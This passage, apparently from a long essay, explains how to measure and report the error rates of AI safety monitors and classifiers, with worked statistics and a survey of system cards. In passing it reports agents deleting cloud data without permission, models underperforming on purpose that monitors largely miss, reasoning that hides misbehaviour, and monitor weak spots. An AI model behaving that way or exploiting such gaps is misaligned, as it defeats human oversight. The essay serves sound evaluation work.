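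A limit of 20% is still high. In an invented example, monitor A scores 1% of harmless cases above every harmful case and the rest below every harmful case. Monitor B scores 90% of harmful cases above every harmless case and mixes the other 10% at random with the harmless ones.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Partial AUROC, 0% to 20% | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Partial AUROC, 0% to 1% | 0 | 0.90 |
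| Detection rate at 0.5% false alarms | 0% | 90% |

Monitor A does better on the first two measures but catches nothing until it has flagged 1% of all harmless cases. Storf and colleagues call their 20% limit a pragmatic way to exclude the irrelevant part of the curve. Their monitors also give whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so there are few thresholds to choose from, and perhaps none close to a given low false-alarm rate.

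### Test results and production traffic

Developers seldom publish false-alarm rates for real traffic, because measuring them requires labeling the traffic. They can easily measure the flag rate, the share of all cases that the system flags. When nearly all cases are harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the flag rate.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report refusal rates for Anthropic's classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset, and also measured refusals on production traffic.

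| System | Refused on WildChat | Refused in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, cheap then expensive | 0.1% (second stage alone) | 0.036% |

Real traffic produced 27% to 64% fewer refusals than the test set. The final version, which adds a probe on the model's activations, flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a December 2025 shadow deployment, where the system scored real traffic without acting on it.

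Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but the comparison probably exaggerates the progress. The older figure, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), is an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A conversation can contain several queries, so the two rates may not measure the same thing. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

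Production figures can also look much better than test results. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass flagged queries to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* says that the company tuned them conservatively and that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have intervened on nearly 40% of the questions. Both figures can be right, because most sessions don't involve graduate-level science, but the 40% is more informative for a working biologist or chemist.

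Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in its testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity-related interventions. Without a starting rate, these reductions don't give a false-alarm rate. But if the updated biology classifier still catches every harmful request that the old one caught, at least 85% of the old interventions were false alarms.

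Rates also depend on the unit being counted. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, so longer sequences have more chances to produce one. Claude Code's monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions. If its errors were independent, a session with 100 such actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, correct or not.

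### Reweighting to a deployment's traffic

A developer can combine the results from each setting to match a deployment's traffic. For each setting, the developer multiplies the expected number of harmful cases by the detection rate, and the expected number of harmless cases by the false-alarm rate. Adding each of these across settings gives the total expected hits and the total expected false alarms.

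Suppose a test contains equal numbers of chats and agent sessions, half of each harmful. The deployment will handle a million cases:

| | Chats | Agent sessions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate in the test | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |
| False-alarm rate in the test | 0.5% | 4% | 2.25% |
| Expected cases | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| of which harmful | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Expected hits | 95 | 700 | 795 |
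| Expected false alarms | 4,500 | 3,960 | 8,460 |
| Expected precision | 2.1% | 15.0% | 8.6% |

The expected detection rate is 795/1,100, or 72%, because most of the harm occurs in agent sessions. The expected false-alarm rate is 0.85%, because most harmless cases are chats. A developer who corrected for the overall base rate but kept the test's pooled rates would expect a precision of 3.9%, less than half the reweighted precision.

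This method assumes that the detection and false-alarm rates within each setting stay the same as in the test. They may not, since even among ordinary chatbot conversations, the refusal rate on WildChat was up to 2.8 times the rate in production. Dividing the settings more finely can help, such as by separating biology questions from other chats, but each new setting needs its own test cases.

The developer can avoid half of the assumption by measuring the false alarm rate on production traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends basing this rate on the deployment's own harmless traffic, or adjusting it to match that traffic.

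Detection rates are harder to check, because real harmful cases are rare and some go unnoticed. Test attacks can be harder or easier to detect than real ones. Apollo Research built artificial attacks to find weaknesses in Claude Code's monitor, and improvements to the monitor cut its miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Human attackers who learn what a monitor misses could raise the real miss rate.

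The base rate is usually uncertain too, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* advises developers to report precision for a range of plausible base rates, and separately for kinds of request with different base rates.

### The economic value score

Precision measures how much of the reviewers' time goes to false alarms, but not whether the harm prevented is worth that time. The economic value score measures this by applying the general skill formula to costs. Its baseline is whichever simple rule costs less, "flag everything" or "flag nothing".

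In the simplest version, every flag leads to a review, a review always stops the harm, and every missed harm costs the same. Let r be the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed harm, and b the base rate. Then

value = [min(r, b) − (r × flag rate + b × miss rate)] / [min(r, b) − r × b]

Each term is an average loss per case, measured in missed harms. The loss is r if the monitor flags everything, b if it flags nothing, and r × b if it is perfect, because a perfect monitor sends only the harmful cases to review.

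Suppose the monitor from the start of this section checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful, and each review costs $10. The monitor flags 1,089 cases and misses ten harmful ones. Reviews would cost $1,000,000 if every case were flagged and $1,000 with a perfect monitor.

| Cost of a missed harm | r | Flag nothing | Use the monitor | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $110,890 | 0.89 |
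| $200 | 5% | $20,000 | $12,890 | 0.37 |
| $100 | 10% | $10,000 | $11,890 | −0.21 |

In the last row, the reviews cost more than the harm they prevent, so the developer would do better without the monitor.

In *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations* (2003), William Briggs and David Ruppert explained that the baseline has to change with the user, because the best rule for someone who knows only the base rate depends on both that rate and the cost of each kind of error. In the terms used here, flagging everything costs less than flagging nothing when b is greater than r. If one case in 1,000 is harmful, this condition holds when a missed harm costs more than 1,000 reviews.

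Rearranging the formula gives a simpler version for each case:

- if flagging nothing is cheaper: value = detection rate − false-alarm rate × [(1 − b) / b] × [r / (1 − r)]
- if flagging everything is cheaper: value = 1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate × [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − r) / r]

The first version falls as r rises and the second increases, so the value peaks where they meet, at r = b. There the bracketed fractions cancel, and both versions reduce to the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The maximum value is therefore the Peirce score, 0.89 for this monitor, and users whose costs give any other r get less.

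With r set to 50%, the first version measures skill in accuracy relative to "never flag", and Finley scored −0.86 on it. Accuracy therefore suits a user for whom a review is half as bad as a missed harm, so that a miss and a false alarm count equally. Few users of a tornado warning or a sabotage monitor weigh the two errors equally.

A monitor has positive value only if r is higher than the share of unflagged cases that are harmful and lower than the monitor's precision. For the example monitor, these limits are 0.01% and 8.3%. Finley's warnings were worth following for anyone whose precautions cost between 0.9% and 28% of the damage they would prevent.

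The same reasoning can help choose between settings of one monitor. Claude Code's fast first filter, used alone, misses fewer dangerous actions than the full system but wrongly blocks far more ordinary ones. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), then in every 10,000 actions the filter alone would catch about one more dangerous action and wrongly block about 810 more ordinary ones. It would be better only if a missed dangerous action did more harm than about 780 wrongful blocks. This threshold is rough because the difference in misses comes from only 52 cases.

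How much damage a false alarm does also depends on the product's design. According to Anthropic, a wrongful block in Claude Code usually leads to only one retry, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. The system involves the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each wrongful block ended the session, the same false-alarm rate would do much more damage.

### When nobody can state the costs

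One objection is that nobody can quantify the harm from the worst misses, such as failing to catch an AI system that sabotages safety research or helps someone build a weapon. Estimates could differ by a factor of thousands, and the score depends on which estimate a developer picks.

The usual reply is to plot the value over the whole range of costs. Briggs and Ruppert did this for rain forecasts in New York in the winter of 2000–2001. The National Weather Service's forecasts for the next day had value for most users. Accuweather's forecasts for 14 days ahead did worse than the best simple rule at every cost ratio, so nobody needed to know their own costs to reject them. The sample was only 63 forecasts, but the method works the same way for a monitor. For the example monitor, at one harmful case in 1,000, the curve runs through these points:

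| A missed harm costs as much as | Value |
|---|---|
| 10 reviews | −0.21 |
| 20 reviews | 0.37 |
| 100 reviews | 0.80 |
| 1,000 reviews | 0.89 |
| 5,000 reviews | 0.49 |
| 10,000 reviews | −0.01 |
| 100,000 reviews | −9.02 |

The value turns negative again at the bottom because the monitor misses a tenth of the harmful cases. When a miss is that expensive, reviewing every case costs less than letting ten harmful ones through.

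Plotting only partly answers the objection. A developer choosing between two monitors can ignore the costs if one curve is higher everywhere, and if the curves cross, needs to know only which side of the crossing the true cost lies on. But for catastrophic harm, the relevant part of the curve is steep (the bottom of the table), so the value depends heavily on a cost that nobody knows.

A developer who reviews this monitor's flags and leaves everything else unread is acting as if catching one harm is worth between 12 and 9,900 reviews, even if they never state a figure. Someone who thinks it is worth more should lower the threshold, add a second safeguard or review more cases.

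Reviewing everything may also be impossible. A team that can read only 1,000 transcripts a week can't fall back on flagging every transcript, however harmful a miss would be. It is more useful for that team to compare how many harmful cases each monitor would put among the 1,000.

Reviews also don't always stop the harm, although the formula assumes they do. The auditors in the sabotage study caught only 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments. If reviewers caught the same share of the harmful cases sent to them, they would stop only 49% of the harm, even with a monitor that has a 90% detection rate.

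## Sample sizes and the contents of a report

A monitor that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless cases may still have a false-alarm rate of almost 0.1%. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 cases would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the test rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. In general, if there are no errors in n cases, the error rate is below about 3/n at the same confidence level.

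Dividing the 3,000 cases evenly among ten languages raises the upper limit on the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% in each language. If one case in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of harmful cases, its precision would be 47% at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 8% at a rate of 1%.

Evidence about detection rates runs out sooner, because most tests have fewer harmful cases to divide. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful cases in every part of a test:

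| Part of the test | Harmful cases | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |
| One of ten languages | 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| One of ten kinds of harm in that language | 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |

The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundredth of the cases gives an interval about ten times as wide. A developer needs four times as many cases to measure the gap between two strata, each half of the test, as precisely as the overall rate.

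### Intervals for small counts

The textbook 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n). It fails for small counts. For example, when a test finds no errors, the interval is 0% ± 0, which wrongly implies that the monitor never makes a mistake.

The Wilson interval, used in the table above, avoids this. It contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors. For k errors in n cases, it is

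(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)

The centre of the interval is roughly the error rate you would get after adding two errors and two correct answers to the data. For no errors in 3,000 cases, the interval runs from 0% to 0.13%. The upper end is a little above 0.1% because a two-sided interval allows only half of the 5% risk on that side.

Claude Code's monitor missed about nine (17%) of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which gives a Wilson interval of 9% to 30% for the miss rate. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data, it missed 5.7%, with an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the overeager actions are probably harder for the monitor to catch.

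### Related cases

These formulas assume that each case is independent of the others. Tests of agents often break this assumption by running each task several times, and tests of classifiers break it by including paraphrases of one request. The effective number of cases is then about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. With 100 tasks and ten runs of each, a correlation of 0.5 makes the 1,000 runs worth about 182 independent cases. If every run of a task gives the same result, they are worth only 100.

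Ignoring this can make a weak result look strong. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work showing that standard errors that account for repeated runs can be more than three times as large as those usually reported. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

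The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the test.
2. Keep all the runs of each task drawn, and recalculate the score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the scores.

For conversation data, the developer resamples whole conversations instead of single messages. Resampling works badly for strata with only a handful of tasks, and if a stratum has no errors, every resample has none. In that case, a cautious upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by the number of tasks, not the number of runs.

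### Two monitors on the same cases

Testing two monitors on the same cases makes a comparison much more precise, because cases that both catch or both miss say nothing about which is better. Here is an invented test with 500 harmful cases:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 370 | 30 |
| A misses | 10 | 90 |

Monitor A catches 80% and monitor B 76%. If these rates came from two separate sets of 500 cases, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −1 to 9 points, and B might be the better monitor. With paired data, the standard error of the difference depends almost entirely on the 40 cases where the monitors disagree:

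√(30 + 10 − 20²/500) / 500 = 1.25 points

The interval is now 1.5 to 6.5 points, so A is very likely better. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish such differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the two sets of scores. Readers can't work out the paired interval from the two rates alone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, includes a large paired comparison. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each one in a simulation. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53%. Treating the flags as independent gives an interval of about 30% to 69% for the reduction, so it is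 unlikely to be due to chance, even though the monitor flagged each model on fewer than one task in 700.

The interval covers only sampling error. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's does. The monitor may therefore have flagged Astra less often partly because it missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. This would explain the whole reduction only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were about half its rate for Sol.

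### Many strata

If a report gives a separate 95% interval for each of 20 independent strata, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval excludes its stratum's true rate. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides each interval's 5% risk of error by the number of strata. For 20 strata, this replaces the 1.96 in the formulas with 3.02 and makes the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. For ten languages with 300 harmless cases each and no false alarms, it raises the upper limit on each language's false-alarm rate from 1% to about 1.75%.

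The correction reduces false findings that a monitor does worse on some groups, but it also makes real weaknesses harder to detect. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of harmful cases overall but 18 out of 100 in one language. If the true rate in that language were also 10%, a result this bad would happen about 1% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if the developer tested only that language, but it does not meet the corrected threshold of 0.25% for 20 groups. A developer should apply the correction before claiming publicly that one group fares worse, but not when deciding which groups to retest. Needless retesting uses a few hundred labels, while ignoring a real problem leaves a group unprotected.

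### Partial pooling

When a stratum has few cases, its own rate is noisy and the overall rate may be wrong for it. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

estimate = (n × stratum's rate + m × overall rate) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of cases in the stratum, and m is larger when the developer expects the strata to be more alike. Suppose the overall miss rate is 10% and m is 50. This means the developer expects the true miss rates in different languages to differ from 10% by about 4 percentage points on average.

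| Harmful cases | Missed | Stratum's own rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 13% |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 21% |
| 500 | 250 | 50% | 46% |

Pooling makes sense in the first row. A language with a true miss rate of 10% would have at least four misses in 20 about 13% of the time, so much of the apparent excess could be luck. In the second row, pooling hides a serious failure. If the true rate were 10%, ten or more misses in 20 would happen only about once in 140,000 tests. The Wilson interval for that language alone is 30% to 70%, which excludes the pooled estimate of 21%.

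Partial pooling usually reduces the average error across strata, but it does so by assuming that no stratum is very unusual. It also changes the estimates for the smallest strata most, and these are often the languages and dialects for which a classifier had the least training data. Smoothed estimates are useful for forecasting how many misses to expect across a product, but they are a poor way to check that every group gets a minimum level of protection, so a developer who publishes them should put the raw counts next to them.

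### A specimen report

The table below shows results for a hypothetical monitor in two settings. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, calculated as if all the cases were independent.

| | Chat | Agent work | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Harmful cases (base rate) | 100 (1%) | 300 (30%) | 400 (3.6%) |
| Hits | 60 | 270 | 330 |
| Misses | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| False alarms | 99 | 140 | 239 |
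| Correct negatives | 9,801 | 560 | 10,361 |
| Detection rate | 60% (50–69%) | 90% (86–93%) | 82.5% (78–86%) |
| False-alarm rate | 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) | 20% (17–23%) | 2.3% (2.0–2.6%) |
| Precision | 38% (31–45%) | 66% (61–70%) | 58% (54–62%) |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy of "never flag" | 99.0% | 70.0% | 96.4% |
| Peirce score | 0.59 (0.49–0.68) | 0.70 (0.65–0.74) | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) |
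| Peirce score of flagging all agent work and no chats | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

The last column alone would make the monitor look better than it is. In that column, the monitor is more accurate than "never flag" and has a Peirce score of 0.80, but it scores only 0.59 in chat and 0.70 in agent work. The pooled score is higher than both because it also counts telling the two settings apart as skill, and a rule based only on the setting would score 0.68.

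In chat, the monitor is less accurate than never flagging anything. The sample is large enough to show this, because the whole interval for the monitor's precision there is below 50%, where false alarms outnumber hits. The monitor could still be worth using in chat, since reviewers would find 60 harmful chats by reading 159. In agent work, the more pressing problem is that it flags one harmless session in five.

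The intervals also show where more testing would help. The detection rate in chat could be anywhere from 50% to 69%. Narrowing that range to about 5 points either way would take around 370 harmful chats. At a base rate of 1%, the developer would have to label about 37,000 chats to find that many.

A real report should also give the monitor's version and threshold, who labelled the cases, how often the labellers agreed, and how many separate tasks the cases came from. If the 300 harmful agent sessions were ten runs each of 30 tasks, and results from runs of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the detection rate would widen from 86–93% to roughly 79–96%.

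### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed most of these elements. They suggested that developers publish a short document with each model that describes its intended use, test data and results. They wanted results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups, and pointed out that such breakdowns make confidence intervals especially important. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), one of the proposal's two example cards was for a toxicity classifier.

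The format suited single-task classifiers better than general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the original template has a section for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. Developers now publish longer documents, often called system cards, and decide for themselves what to include.

AI companies have also decided whether to publish a report at all. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments, but Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. When the card appeared, Fortune reported that Google planned to issue fuller safety reports only "once per model family", and that OpenAI would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company didn't consider it a frontier model.

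Outside groups have tried to compare what developers disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded how much detail seven developers gave about their tests of dangerous capabilities, and whether they included human or AI baselines. For biological and chemical risks, it rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed, with both baselines, and found no tests for these risks for DeepSeek R1. It did not cover how well monitors detect models using dangerous capabilities. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format for all evaluations and a tool that continuously tracks what developers make public.

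### Reports from 2026

Astra's system card contains much of what the specimen report does, though not in one table.

| Item | What OpenAI gives for monitors of Astra |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The same monitors' results on GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Base rate | Flag rates in simulated internal coding work (0.063% of tasks for serious misbehaviour) |
| Breakdown | By test environment and by whether the monitor sees the model's reasoning, its actions or both |
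| Sample sizes | 54,218 paired coding tasks; 400 questions and 50 coding tasks, with three runs each, in tests of deliberate underperformance |
| Intervals | 95% Wilson intervals in the tests of deliberate underperformance |

A monitor's flag rate isn't the base rate of misbehaviour, because the monitor misses some misbehaviour and flags some harmless work. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests don't represent ordinary traffic, so readers can't use them to calculate precision in production.

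The breakdown is the most informative part of a report because an average can hide large differences between tests. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. In another, OpenAI told the model to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the first layer of the production monitor caught almost none of this behavior.

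OpenAI leaves out some results based on fewer than three positive cases. This is sensible, but the threshold is low, because even a monitor that catches three out of three has a Wilson interval of 44% to 100%. OpenAI is more careful in the card's commentary, where it traces one apparent difference between Astra and Sol to just two misses and says the difference doesn't seem meaningful. The intervals for the 50 coding tasks may be too narrow. If OpenAI treated the three runs of each task as independent but they nearly always agreed, the correct intervals would be up to 1.7 times as wide.

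Other developers organise their reporting differently. Anthropic published the results for Claude Code's monitor in engineering posts. These give a sample size for each set of test actions, and a later experiment used human testers as a baseline. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) groups its safety tests by type of risk, under malicious use and loss of control. This grouping helps show what kind of harm a model might do, but not whether chat users and agent users are equally protected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, wrote in *GPT-5.6: The System Card* that OpenAI's cards lack much of what Anthropic's contain. Without a common format, readers have to rely on such judgements or work through hundreds of pages.

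### Attackers and costs

A table of miss rates by language and kind of harm could show attackers where a safeguard is weakest. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on Astra's safeguards, with details it left out of the public version because they might help attackers.

A published list of weaknesses would save attackers some work. They can look for weak spots without one, as researchers did when they got past a model's safeguards by translating their prompts, but probing takes time and can get an account banned. False-alarm rates, sample sizes and intervals are almost useless to an attacker, and they are what a wrongly flagged user or a prospective customer most needs. Miss rates for narrow topics in weapons research are much more sensitive. A developer can show those to outside auditors, or publish them once it has fixed the problem.

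Secrecy about broad weaknesses is harder to justify. OpenAI said publicly that it probably couldn't catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform in secret. Other developers and governments can learn from this disclosure not to put too much trust in a low score on a dangerous-capability test, while it gives a human attacker very little help.

The other complaint is that these measurements take too much labelling. Developers can usually avoid this because the two error rates come from different cases, so they can measure the detection rate on a test set full of harmful cases and the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic. Measuring detection rates to within 5 points in ten settings could take 3,700 harmful cases, and finding those in traffic with a base rate of 1% instead would mean labelling 370,000 cases.

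Much of the specimen report takes almost no extra work. A developer who has calculated a pooled score already has the four counts and usually knows which product each case came from, so calculating the baselines and intervals takes a few minutes. *Evaluation Cards* deliberately avoids a compulsory checklist, which keeps the burden low for small developers but also lets any developer leave out the setting that looks worst. Requiring only the two-by-two table for each product would prevent most such omissions, and readers could calculate the other figures themselves.
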